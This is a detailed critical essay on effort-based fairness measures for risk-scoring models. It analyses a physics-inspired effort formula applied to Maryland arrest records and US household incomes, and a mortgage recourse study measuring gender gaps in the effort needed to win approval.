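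The individual criterion allows the model to treat the two women differently, but does not require it to help the one who had the harder time. The model would still pass if it treated them identically, or if it rated the woman who grew up poor as 28 points more likely to default. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not require better outcomes for people who try harder, because that would mean taking sides in an unsettled debate about merit.

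The criterion is stricter for people who made similar efforts but have different totals. If two people made equal efforts and their totals differ by 0.4, the distance between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28, so the model has to give them closer scores.

The group criterion, *Ŷ* ⊥ *G* | *E*, requires that the prediction *Ŷ* not depend on the protected group *G* among people who made the same effort *E*. An auditor sorts people into narrow bands of effort and compares the groups' average predicted risk within each band. Demographic parity compares whole groups, so a lender could fail that test and still pass this one if the groups' efforts differed.

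This is close to Roemer's ideal, except that he compares effort across types by rank, while the formula puts everyone on a single scale. Changing *m* for one group moves its members into different bands and can change the audit's result. Like demographic parity, the criterion can conflict with accuracy, because groups in the same band may default at different rates.

### When a barrier pushes back

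Newton's law gives the net force, meaning whatever is left after opposing forces have partly canceled each other. If *P* is the effort a person applies and *R* is the resistance they meet, then *ma* = *P* − *R*, and so

*P* = *ma* + *R*.

Nguyen and colleagues assume there is no friction, which sets *R* to zero. They don't analyze what happens when this assumption fails, but the result follows from the equation. A worker might take a second job because her employer has cut her hours, and end the year with the same income. Her acceleration is zero, so *ma* is zero, although *P* may be very large. The version with σ gives her a score of half her inertia, the same as someone equally disadvantaged who kept an undemanding job and made little effort.

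A barrier can therefore enter the equation as mass or as an opposing force, and the formula recognizes only mass. Here are four people, with invented numbers:

| | Inertia *m* | Resistance *R* | Effort applied *P* | Improvement *a* | Formula *ma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Barrier as mass | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Barrier as opposing force | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
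| Stronger opposing force | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last three people all apply an effort of 20, but the formula credits them with 20, 10 and 0.

Mass only makes it harder to move forward, while an opposing force takes effort to withstand even when a person stands still. An employer who demands twice as much proof of ability before promoting someone adds something like mass. Rising rent, a sick parent, or police who keep arresting people for conduct they ignore elsewhere are more like opposing forces.

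A larger inertia *m* can fully account for resistance that grows in proportion to progress, because if *R* = *ka*, then *P* = (*m* + *k*)*a*. But no value of *m* can account for resistance that exists when progress is zero, because *ma* is then zero.

Mass is also a poor analogy for disadvantage because a heavy object is as hard to slow down as it is to speed up. If poverty worked like mass, a given setback would reduce a poor person's income less than a rich person's. But a setback can reduce a poor person's income more, because someone without the savings to repair a broken-down car can lose their job.

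A frictionless object also keeps its speed without any push. Since yearly income corresponds to speed, the metaphor implies that a person who has earned $45,000 a year for a decade did so without effort. The implication for arrests is worse, because the formula gives more credit to someone who stops getting arrested than to someone who had no arrests at all, even if both lived with the same pressures. Someone with no arrests in any of four years has zero acceleration and an effort of 0.5*m*. A neighbor with the same inertia who had four arrests in the second year and none in the fourth has an acceleration of −2 and an effort of 0.88*m*.

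Massin's own account treats these cases differently. It holds that the intensity of an effort equals the resistance it meets, and that any "surplus" force, the part that produces acceleration, adds nothing to that intensity. So someone who holds a kite steady in the wind or pushes hard on a door that won't open is making an effort, even though the kite or door doesn't move.

Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, distinguishes the magnitude of an effort, all the force a person exerts, from its intensity, the part that meets an opposing force. In the equation, magnitude is *ma* + *R* and intensity is *R*, so the formula's *ma* is neither. Massin suggests that inertia might also count as resistance, as when a passenger tenses their stomach muscles to stay upright while a train brakes. Intensity would then include *ma*, but the formula would still leave out *R*. In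 reply to a reviewer, he considers measuring effort from mass and acceleration alone, and sees no decisive objection but thinks this "overlooks a key aspect", because the resistance is part of the task. Gauchot (2025), in *Overcoming Oneself, the World and Others*, a doctoral thesis that Massin supervised, goes further and distinguishes efforts from other actions by their aim of overcoming resistance.

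The philosophical case for force therefore supports a formula that includes *R*, but such a formula is hard to apply in practice. A credit or court record shows how a person's results changed, which gives at best *a*, and one equation is not enough to solve for both *P* and *R*. An auditor would need other evidence, such as hours worked, job applications sent or police stops.

The formula counts help as effort because net force includes help as well as hindrance. If *H* is the help a person receives, then *ma* = *P* + *H* − *R*. When parents cover the rent while their daughter trains for a better job, her effort score rises once she starts earning the higher salary. Assigning a lower *m* to people from comfortable homes offsets this on average, but it does not distinguish those whose parents helped from those whose parents did not.

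Disadvantage can also reduce a person's strength. When an adult and a child lift the same pumpkin at the same speed, they exert the same force, but the child finds it harder. Massin says that difficulty depends on both the intensity of the effort and the person's capacities, and that sports scientists capture this by dividing the force someone exerts by the most they could exert. Poor schooling or bad health in childhood might lower that maximum. The formula can handle this, because dividing by a smaller maximum has the same effect as multiplying by a larger *m*. The result would then measure how hard the task was for that person, which may be closer to what a judge or lender wants to know.

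### A survey about trajectories

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether ordinary people care about the trajectory of a record when they judge fairness. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses in January 2025 and recruited US residents with at least a bachelor's degree through the survey platform Prolific. After excluding six people who failed attention checks, they had 149 participants.

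The researchers randomly assigned each participant to judge either criminal defendants, using yearly arrests, or households, using yearly income. The records were real, apart from small changes to create close matches. Participants saw graphs covering four years, in sets of five people. One person, K, served as the reference, and the other four differed from K in a planned way:

| | Similar total to K | Different total from K |
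|---|---|---|
| Similar trajectory to K | Person A | Person C |
| Different trajectory from K | Person B | Person D |

For each pair, participants rated how much the trajectories differed, how much the totals differed, and how different the two people were overall. They then saw a model's risk score for K, which they could accept or correct, and assigned a "fair" risk score to each of the other four. The score represented a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime if released on bail, or a household's risk of not paying off a monthly credit card balance. The researchers paid bonuses for answers that a scoring method rated as honest and for well-argued explanations.

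Differences in trajectory predicted participants' judgments better than differences in totals did. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one:

| Judgment | Record | Correlation with trajectory | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | Arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overall similarity | Income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gap in assigned risk | Arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |
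| Gap in assigned risk | Income | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Participants also cited the trajectory more often than the total when explaining their risk scores. Among those who judged defendants, 43% of the usable explanations mentioned only the trajectory and 21% only the total. For households, the figures were 42% and 16%. One participant gave two people the same risk score regardless of their totals because "they both are trending upward".

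The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat all 1,788 comparisons as independent, although each participant made twelve. The gaps are large and appear for both kinds of record, so the conclusion that trajectory mattered more is probably right for these graphs. But a line graph makes a trend easier to see than a total, and a table of figures might have produced a smaller difference. Nguyen and colleagues also report regressions in which trajectory and total together explained only 15% of the variation in assigned risk gaps for arrests and 20% for income.

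The experiment tested only half of the formula. Participants learned nothing about anyone's childhood or other disadvantages, so their answers cannot show how much extra credit, if any, people would give a defendant for inertia such as growing up poor.

The experiment also doesn't show that participants were rewarding effort. They had to rate the risk of violent crime or nonpayment, and a trend helps predict both, so a participant who cared only about accuracy would also rate a defendant with falling arrests differently from one with rising arrests. One participant weighed a defendant's high total against his falling trend and concluded that the defendant and K had a similar "likelihood of reoffending", which is a forecast. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on criminal careers in which criminologists define acceleration as an increase in how often someone offends and use such patterns to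 predict reoffending.

The correlations would look the same either way, partly because they reflect the size of the gap between two risk scores but not which person scored lower. Researchers could follow up by showing participants identical graphs for people with different childhoods, or by asking separately what each person is likely to do and what each deserves.

The answer would affect the individual criterion because Nguyen and colleagues use the survey to set one of their two values for α, the weight on effort. That value is 0.66 for income and 0.60 for arrests. If participants were forecasting, those numbers measure how useful they thought a trend was for prediction, which is a poor basis for deciding how much effort should count in a test of fairness.

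## The force formula applied to Maryland arrests and US household incomes

Nguyen and colleagues tested their formula on court records from Maryland and a national survey of household finances. For each data set, they trained several models, calculated each person's effort, and checked the models against their two fairness criteria. Neither data set recorded whether people had grown up poor, so they estimated inertia from race, and this choice greatly affects the results.

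### The records

The Maryland records come from the Client Legal Utility Engine (CLUE), a database that Matthew Stubenberg built at the Maryland Volunteer Lawyers Service. According to the University of Baltimore School of Law's *Get a CLUE*, it copies cases from the state courts' public search site into a searchable form. The ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Profile* reports that Stubenberg created it to improve a tool for expunging criminal records (removing them from public view). Expunged cases should disappear from the public site, so some people in the database may have cleaner records only because a lawyer helped them.

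Nguyen and colleagues used more than five million cases from 2012 to 2020. After cleaning the data, they had about 25,000 defendants with an arrest between 2016 and 2018, and they trained models to predict who would be rearrested for a violent offense within a year. The models used three years of history, including pending cases and different kinds of past arrests and convictions. The effort formula uses only the number of arrests that led to charges.

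They also set the cut-off for "high risk" at a score of about 0.40, so that 62% of felony defendants would fall below it. They took the 62% from a Justice Department report on how many felony defendants were released before trial between 1990 and 2004. This assumes that the people who stayed in jail were the riskiest, although some stay because they can't afford bail.

The household data come from a yearly survey by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. About a third of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Description of the Survey*. Nguyen and colleagues linked the surveys from 2019 to 2022 and found 704 households with data for all four years.

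The survey records income in ranges, and the analysis used the bottom of each range. If one range runs from $50,000 to $75,000, a household whose income rises from $74,000 to $76,000 seems to gain $25,000, while one whose income rises from $51,000 to $74,000 seems to gain nothing.

The choice of years matters even more. With four years of data, average acceleration is half the difference between the fourth year and the second, here 2022 and 2020. A waiter who lost his job in the pandemic and later got it back could therefore show a large improvement, while a nurse who worked throughout at the same pay would show none.

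### A carried balance is not a missed payment

Nguyen and colleagues say the household models predict missed credit card payments, but the survey asked how often people had "carried an unpaid balance" in the past 12 months. The researchers coded "never" as 0 and every other answer as a missed payment. Someone who carries a balance has not paid the full bill but may have made every required payment on time.

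In 2022, 48% of credit card holders carried a balance at least once, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking and Credit*. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey reports that repayment behavior was similar to earlier years. The US Government Accountability Office's *Credit Cards* (2023), which examined more than 650,000 accounts, found that even in the highest band of credit scores, almost 35% of active accounts carried a balance between 2013 and 2019. By contrast, fewer than 1% of active accounts were 90 or more days late between 2019 and 2021.

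The household models therefore predict who borrows on a card, not who fails to repay. This difference matters for an audit by race because 78% of Black cardholders carried a balance in 2022, compared with 42% of White cardholders. A lender that treated these predictions as risks of nonpayment would greatly overstate the risk for everyone, and by more percentage points for Black applicants.

### Race as a proxy for childhood poverty

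Nguyen and colleagues estimated inertia for each racial group by dividing its national child poverty rate in 2012 by the highest rate, 39%.

| Group | Child poverty rate, 2012 | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13% | 0.33 |
| Asian | 14% | 0.36 |
| Pacific Islander | 25% | 0.64 |
| American Indian | 36% | 0.92 |
| Black | 39% | 1.00 |

They call race an "imperfect proxy", and it is a poor one for judging individuals, since 61% of Black children were not poor in 2012 and 13% of White children were. A White adult who grew up poor gets an inertia of 0.33, while a Black adult from a wealthy family gets 1. The two loan applicants with identical files are both White, so they would get the same inertia and, if their incomes had followed the same path, the same effort score. The audit would not detect the difference in background that the formula was meant to represent.

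The rates also describe the wrong generation. A 45-year-old who answered the survey in 2022 was a child in the 1980s, and most children who were poor in 2012 were still too young to answer it.

Dividing one poverty rate by another also assumes that people who did not grow up poor have no inertia. If they have an inertia of 0 and people who grew up poor have 1, the average is 0.13 for White people and 0.39 for Black people, a ratio of one to three. But someone with no inertia would get an effort score of zero whatever they did. If growing up poor instead doubles a person's inertia from 1 to 2, the averages are 1.13 and 1.39, or 0.81 and 1 after dividing by the larger. The same poverty rates can therefore produce a large or a fairly small racial difference in inertia, and Nguyen and colleagues give no evidence for the large one.

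### What this does to effort scores

The table below applies *E* = *m* × σ(*a*) to these inertias, with income in units of $10,000. The scores are calculated from the published equations and are not results from the audit.

| Change in yearly income, 2020 to 2022 | White household | Black household |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by $40,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Falls by $20,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| No change | 0.17 | 0.50 |
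| Rises by $20,000 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Rises by $40,000 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

A White household can never score above 0.33, even if it becomes extremely rich, while a Black household whose income doesn't change scores 0.50. A White household whose income rises by $20,000 gets the same score, 0.24, as a Black household whose income falls by about $22,650. Any Black household that loses less than about $13,900 in income scores higher than every White household.

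The formula's designers may want some of this, because a family that faces strong headwinds may work very hard just to limit its losses. But these scores are based on the assumption that race alone reveals how strong the headwinds were.

### The individual fairness scores

The distance in the individual criterion depends on total income as well as effort. To put total income on a scale from 0 to 1, Nguyen and colleagues use

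*S* = 2σ(*X*/200,000) − 1,

where *X* is a household's income over all four years in dollars. This makes a given difference matter more at low incomes. Households earning $10,000 and $20,000 a year are 0.10 apart on this scale, while those earning $110,000 and $120,000 are only 0.03 apart.

A pair of households scores 1 if the gap in their predicted risks is no larger than the distance between them. Otherwise, the pair scores 1 minus the excess. For example, two households that are 0.10 apart and have predicted risks of 20% and 50% score 0.80, because the gap of 0.30 exceeds the distance by 0.20. A model's overall score is the average over all pairs, of which 704 households make 247,456.

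Nguyen and colleagues scored three household models. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while random forest and XGBoost each combine many decision trees. The last column uses the weights the researchers derived from their survey about trajectories.

| Model | Correct predictions | Fairness score, equal weights | Fairness score, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 64.25% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
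| Logistic regression | 72.46% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 65.70% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Random forest gets the best fairness score, but logistic regression is the most accurate. The accuracy figures come from the 30% of households kept out of training, roughly 210, so the difference in accuracy between these two models is about 14 households.

The Maryland scores are higher and closer together. With equal weights, LightGBM (another method that combines decision trees) scores 0.951, a single decision tree scores 0.946, and logistic regression scores 0.928. The scale for total arrests is very steep at the low end. A person with one arrest is 0.46 away from someone with none, while a person with four arrests is only 0.04 away from someone with twenty.

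A model can score high without treating anyone well. If it gives everyone the same risk, it scores a perfect 1, because the gap between any two predictions is zero and can't exceed any distance. Moving all predictions halfway toward their average can't lower the score and will usually raise it. XGBoost may have scored worst only because its predictions were more spread out, though Nguyen and colleagues do not test this. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by using the criterion as a limit on a decision-maker who is also trying to make useful decisions. Anyone who uses it to grade models should at least report accuracy as well.

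The race-based inertia also makes the test more lenient about racial gaps. Take a White and a Black household with identical, flat incomes. Their totals are the same, and their efforts are 0.17 and 0.50. With equal weights, the distance between them is

√(0.5 × 0.33²) = 0.24.

A model could therefore rate the Black household's risk at 64% and the White household's at 40% without a penalty. If both households had the same inertia, the distance would be zero, and the same predictions would carry a penalty of 0.24 for the pair. Nguyen and colleagues do not list race among the features for the household models, but other features could produce such a gap indirectly.

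The permitted gap grows as both households' incomes rise. If both incomes rise by $20,000, the gap reaches 34 percentage points, and it may favor either household.

### Comparing groups with the same effort

For the group criterion, Nguyen and colleagues used bands of effort 0.1 wide. Within each band, they divided the lowest group's average predicted risk by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means all groups have the same average risk. They ignored any group with fewer than ten people in a band.

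They first calculated the same ratio for everyone at once, without considering effort:

| Data | Model | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Households | Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Households | Random forest | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Maryland | LightGBM | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Maryland | Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
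| Maryland | Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

The low figures for race in the household data are to be expected. Nationally, 42% of White cardholders and 78% of Black cardholders carried a balance, a ratio of 0.54, so even a perfectly accurate model would get a low figure.

When Nguyen and colleagues compared households within bands of effort, random forest was still best for race and age. For sex, it was among the worst in the bands from 0.4 to 0.6, and XGBoost was best in the highest band. They suggest that a lender that cares most about equality between the sexes might prefer XGBoost, to avoid discouraging people from making more effort.

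The trouble is that race largely determines who is in each band. These are again calculations from the published equations:

| Effort band | White households in the band | Black households in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Between a fall of $16,900 and a rise of $8,100 | Falls of $27,700 to $43,900 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises of $8,100 to $43,900 | Falls of $16,900 to $27,700 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | None | Falls of up to $8,100 |
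| 0.5 to 0.6 | None | No change, or rises of up to $8,100 |

In the effort band from 0.2 to 0.3, the audit compares White households whose incomes rose with Black households whose incomes fell sharply. If the model predicts different risks for the two groups, an auditor can't tell whether it is unfair or is correctly accounting for the Black households' recent loss of income. Black households with stable incomes have no White households to compare with, and the published chart for race ends at an effort of about 0.3.

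This also changes the meaning of the result for sex, because no White or Asian household can reach an effort of 0.4, and so none are included in the comparison of men and women in the highest bands. A lender that switched to XGBoost on this evidence would be choosing a model for all its customers based on a pattern among a minority of them. XGBoost is also the least accurate of the three models and has the worst individual fairness score. Since a group needs only ten people to count, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

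The Maryland audit has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues report that racial disparities were generally smaller in the higher bands for all three models, and conclude that the models seem to give people the right incentive. But White defendants can't score above 0.33 either, so any comparison above 0.4 is between other groups. If only one group has enough people in a band, the ratio is automatically 1 unless the auditor drops that band.

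### Arrests as a measure of policing

The Maryland audit uses arrests both to measure effort and to define the outcome, so policing affects both. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that many tools for predicting rearrest are treated as objective because they make the same prediction for two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. Identical predictions can still be unfair if police are more likely to arrest one of them for the same conduct.

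Cofone and Khern-am-nuai try to measure such bias in the COMPAS data. Depending on the method, they find a gap of 12.42% to 19.01% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people, which they interpret as racial bias. That interpretation assumes that the matched groups offend at the same rate, which arrest data alone can't establish.

A constant difference in policing still affects scores under the force formula, even though the formula looks at changes over time. Suppose two people with the same inertia *m* each commit ten offenses in the second year and none in the fourth. Police make an arrest for one offense in five where the first person lives, and for one in ten where the second lives. The first person goes from two arrests to none and scores 0.73*m*, while the second goes from one to none and scores 0.62*m*, although both reduced their offending by the same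 amount.

Heavier policing disadvantages people whose conduct gets worse. If the same two people go from no offenses to ten, the first scores 0.27*m* and the second 0.38*m*. An auditor can't correct both errors by giving residents of heavily policed areas a larger inertia, because that would raise both the score that was too low and the one that was already too high.

A change in policing can also look like a change in effort. If someone commits ten offenses each year but police start making arrests for one in five instead of one in ten, their arrests rise from one to two a year and their score falls from 0.50*m* to 0.38*m*. Jail has the opposite effect. Someone who had four arrests in the second year and spent the fourth year in jail might have no new arrests, and would get the same 0.88*m* as someone who had stopped offending.

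With race-based inertia, a worsening record can score higher than an improving one. A White defendant who goes from four arrests to none scores 0.29, while a Black defendant who goes from none to one scores 0.38. A judge who read these scores as measures of effort would conclude that the Black defendant had tried harder to stay out of trouble.

### How to manipulate an effort score

Nguyen and colleagues warn of "fairwashing" through the choice of time steps or inertia. For example, suppose a household earns $40,000 in the third of five years and $60,000 in each of the others. An auditor who uses the first four years compares the fourth with the second and finds no change. An auditor who uses the last four compares the fifth with the third and finds a rise of $20,000, which increases the score from 0.50*m* to 0.73*m*.

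Inertia is easier to abuse, because a pair lowers the fairness score only when the gap between their predictions exceeds the distance between them. Anything that makes two people look more different allows a larger gap. Suppose all households have flat incomes and the same inertia. If an auditor then tosses a coin to set each household's inertia to 0.33 or 1, about half of all pairs will differ in effort by 0.33. No pair's distance shrinks, so the model's fairness score stays the same or rises, even though the new inertia values are random. A good score is therefore not evidence that the inertia values measure disadvantage.

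The choice of units also affects the score. A White household whose income rises by $20,000 scores 0.24 in units of $10,000, 0.33 in units of $1,000, and 0.17 in units of $100,000, which is almost what it would score if nothing had changed. An auditor could limit this freedom of choice by publishing the years, units and inertia values before seeing any model's predictions, much as the researchers preregistered their survey.

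If a lender used the formula to make decisions and not only to audit them, the people being scored could manipulate it as well. Research on strategic classification studies how people adapt their recorded features to a decision rule, and *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) extends it to questions of fairness and effort. The force formula would be easy to manipulate because the third year's income has no effect on it. A self-employed person who delayed $10,000 of billing from the third year to the fourth would raise their score from 0.50*m* to 0.62*m* without doing any more work.

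### What better data would fix

Records of each person's childhood would remove the need to use race. Nguyen and colleagues call for more data of this kind, including on disability. Such data already exist for some purposes. For example, the linked records that Bakker and colleagues used include parents' income. An auditor with similar records could distinguish the two women with identical loan applications, but would still need evidence on how much inertia a poor childhood should add.

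Better financial data would solve several other problems. Exact incomes would replace the ranges, a longer period would remove the need to compare everything with 2020, and credit files would show which borrowers missed payments. The arrest data would be harder to fix because no database contains the offenses that police never discovered, though jail dates and police patrol records would help.

Other defects would remain even with perfect data. The formula would still ignore two of the four years and give a person with a steadily clean record less credit than one whose record had improved. The first of these is easy to repair. An auditor could fit a straight line through all four yearly figures and use its slope,

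[3(*x*₄ − *x*₁) + (*x*₃ − *x*₂)]/10,

in which every year counts. This would make a single unusual year less decisive, but a flat record would still have a slope of zero, whether it contained no arrests or five every year.

The individual criterion doesn't specify which of two people should get the higher predicted risk. This is harder to fix, because Nguyen and colleagues chose it on purpose to stay out of the debate about merit. An auditor could add a rule that when two people have the same total income or arrests, the one with the higher effort score must never get the higher predicted risk. That would stop a model from penalizing people for having overcome more. It would also require the auditor to defend the effort scores, because any error in someone's inertia could force a lender or court to rank two people in the wrong order.

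## Mortgages: how much a rejected applicant would still have to change

The force formula requires years of records and an estimate of each person's inertia. A lender can avoid both by asking how much a rejected applicant would still have to change to win approval. Computer scientists call these changes recourse, and they measure effort by how hard the easiest sufficient changes would be. The 2026 mortgage study by Fang and colleagues applies this idea to real loans.

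### Two ways to price a change

Early papers on fair recourse measured the difficulty of a change in different ways. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) measure how far a rejected person is from the nearest point at which the model would approve them. They average these distances over each group's rejected members and train models to make the averages equal. Their formula allows some features to be harder to change than others, but their main experiments treated all features as equally hard to change. The gains often failed to carry over to new people. On German credit data, their simplest version closed 80% of the gap between women and men in the training cases and none of it in the test cases.

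Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, follow Roemer and measure the effort a change takes by how far a person would have to rise in rank within their own group. In the earlier example of two types, incomes run from $20,000 to $60,000 in type A and from $40,000 to $120,000 in type B. Going from $40,000 to $60,000 moves someone up two places in type A but only one in type B, so the same raise takes twice as much effort in type A. This measure fails at the top of a group, because the highest earner in type A could double their income without gaining a place, and the formula would count only a fixed minimum effort.

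One test of fairness compares how much effort each group needs to gain a given reward. On data about students' grades, this test made the same model look unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the size of the reward.

### The cheapest way to get approved

Fang and colleagues use a distance with a price on each feature. An applicant's effort is

*c* = min √(Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ²), such that the model approves *x* + *δ*,

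where *x* is the applicant's file, *δ*ⱼ is the change in feature *j*, and *W*ⱼ reflects how costly that feature is to change. Only feasible changes count, since nobody can get younger or add half a co-borrower. For features that applicants can't change, the researchers set *W* to 100 million, which prices them out of every plan.

Finding the cheapest change usually means solving a separate problem for each applicant, but logistic regression offers a shortcut. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient *w*ⱼ, adds up the results, and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. If an applicant falls short by *s*, their effort is

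*c* = *s* / √(Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²/*W*ⱼ),

provided the changes it implies are feasible. Effort is therefore lower when the features that matter most to the model are cheap to change.

An invented model has two features, credit score and income, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6. Both features have a weight of 1 in the effort calculation, and changes are measured in standard deviations, which are 50 points for credit score and $50,000 for income. An applicant who falls 0.5 short of approval needs an effort of at least 0.5/√(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5. Gaining 20 points and $15,000, or 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, takes the least effort and closes the gap, because 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Raising the credit score alone would take about 31 points and an effort of about 0.63.

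The effort gap is the difference in average effort between two groups' rejected members. To reduce it, Fang and colleagues train the model to minimize its prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the gap. A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap.

### When one change brings about others

A raise can also improve someone's credit score by making it easier to pay bills on time. The causal version of effort counts only what the applicant does directly, so it includes the raise but not the resulting improvement in credit score.

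In the example, suppose each standard deviation of extra income adds half a standard deviation to the credit score. Income then has an effective coefficient of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and the effort the applicant needs falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√(0.64 + 1) = 0.39. The route that takes the least effort is now a raise of about $15,000, which by itself adds nearly 8 points to the credit score, plus direct work on the score to add another 12.

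Here, the causal version divides every applicant's effort by about 1.28. The divisor is the same for all applicants in any logistic model if the causal links and the effort needed per unit of change are the same for everyone. For a given model, the causal version therefore changes the gap between the two groups' average efforts but not their ratio.

Fang and colleagues estimated the causal links from the mortgage data, assuming that nothing outside the data affects two features at once. But growing up poor can lower both income and credit scores, and the data don't include it. Their estimates may therefore overstate how much a raise would improve a person's credit score.

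Causal links also make it possible to compare individuals. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, require that reversing a rejection would have taken a person the same effort if they had belonged to a different protected group. To test this for a rejected woman, Fang and colleagues calculate the file she would have had as a man, then compare the effort needed to get each file approved.

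Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, argue that it is often unclear what changing someone's race would mean, because race is closely linked to birthplace, ethnicity and economic status. They keep such characteristics fixed and ask what different starting conditions would explain a different decision for the same person. An auditor can then compare across groups how far those conditions are from the real ones.

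### Mortgages that lenders had already granted

Fang and colleagues needed both the borrower's sex and the later history of the loan, so they combined two sources. Federal mortgage disclosure records include sex, and Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes payment histories. The sources share no identifier, so the researchers matched loans by three-digit ZIP code, occupancy type, purpose, balance and interest rate, and kept only unique matches. This gave them 16,250 loans from 2018. They analyzed the 9,195 loans whose borrower was listed as female or male.

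| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 3,794 | 5,401 |
| Fell at least 90 days behind | 6.91% | 6.83% |
| Average credit score | 743 | 744 |
| Average income | $88,000 | $131,000 |
| Average loan balance | $193,000 | $223,000 |
| Average debt as a share of property value | 65% | 70% |

Everyone in the table got a mortgage. The researchers acknowledge that a "rejected" applicant in their study is a borrower whom their model would have turned down. People whom real lenders reject probably have weaker applications, and the effort gap among them could be larger, smaller or reversed.

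The model was also very strict. Of all borrowers, 93% never fell 90 days behind, but the model classified only 71.9% correctly, so at least four in five of the borrowers it rejected did not default.

### How solid the gap is

The ordinary model already came close to demographic parity, and adding a penalty for unequal approval rates made no visible difference. But in the run that Fang and colleagues chart in detail, the rejected women were generally farther from approval than the rejected men. The researchers call this "masked inequality" because an audit of approval rates would miss it. They report similar gaps in models trained to equalize error rates or predictive value.

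But the gap varied widely across their five runs. The largest difference between the cumulative distributions of effort for women and men averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.093, on a scale from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Another measure, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, averaged 0.30. In the usual form of that test, the statistic averages about 0.17 for two samples from the same population, and statisticians normally conclude that two groups differ only if it exceeds 0.46. If Fang and colleagues used that form, chance could explain the difference in a typical run.

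Neither measure shows which group is farther from approval. The researchers call their results "clear evidence" of masked inequality, which seems too strong. The results give lenders good reason to check for effort gaps, but they don't establish that women face one.

### What it costs to close the gap

The next table compares the ordinary model with models trained to reduce the gap. AUC is the chance that a model gives a better score to a random borrower who repaid than to a random borrower who defaulted. Return on capital is interest revenue minus expected loss, divided by an estimate of how much more than the expected loss the lender could lose in a very bad year. Money amounts are averages per approved loan.

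| Model | Cut in gap | AUC | Expected loss | Interest revenue | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.724 | $7,251 | $9,972 | 0.115 |
| Plain version, λ = 0.04 | 10% | 0.724 | $7,186 | $9,866 | 0.115 |
| Plain version, λ = 0.8 | 60% | 0.722 | $7,131 | $9,401 | 0.103 |
| Causal version, λ = 0.04 | 91% | 0.669 | $8,770 | $9,698 | 0.037 |
| Causal version, λ = 0.8 | 96% | 0.650 | $8,899 | $9,964 | 0.040 |

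The plain version cut the gap by more than half and reduced the return on capital by about a tenth. The causal version cut the gap by over 90%, but the return fell by about two thirds. These results depend on the type of model. When Fang and colleagues used a support vector machine instead of logistic regression, both versions cut the gap by 60 to 70% and barely changed the lender's finances. For the comparison of individuals, the largest penalty in the logistic model removed 99.7% of the difference between borrowers and their imagined counterparts of the other sex, and the return stayed at 0.115.

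The expected losses are based on each model's own predictions of default, not on actual defaults. A higher figure could mean that a model approved riskier borrowers, or only that it predicted a higher risk of default for equally risky borrowers.

### Closing the gap without helping anyone

A lender can shrink the gap by rejecting more people. Suppose a model rejects two women who need efforts of 0.4 and 0.6, while the men it rejects need 0.4 on average. If the lender also rejects a woman who needs only 0.2, the women's average falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the gap disappears, although nobody is better off and one more woman has lost her loan. Something similar may have happened in the mortgage study, since Fang and colleagues suggest that the plain version reduced revenue because it rejected some borrowers who had only just qualified.

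The gap also shrinks if the effort everyone needs falls by the same proportion. Suppose three rejected women need efforts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three rejected men need 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If a new model divides all six figures by ten, the gap between the averages falls by 90%, from 0.1 to 0.01, but the women still need a third more effort than the men on average.

This may explain an odd result in the causal version. At the smallest penalty, the average gap fell by 91%, but the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which isn't affected by such rescaling, rose from 0.31 to 0.38. It reached 0.47 at the next penalty and fell to 0.17 only at the largest. These figures vary so much between runs that the rise could be chance, but they provide no evidence that the two distributions became more alike at low penalties.

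Equal averages can hide large differences. If three women need efforts of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and three men need 0.4 each, both groups average 0.4, but one woman needs far more effort than anyone else. Gupta and colleagues suggest equalizing whole distributions as a next step.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme failure in simulations of Gupta and colleagues' method over repeated rounds. In one experiment, the decision boundary gradually reversed, until the recommended changes would have made people's qualifications worse.

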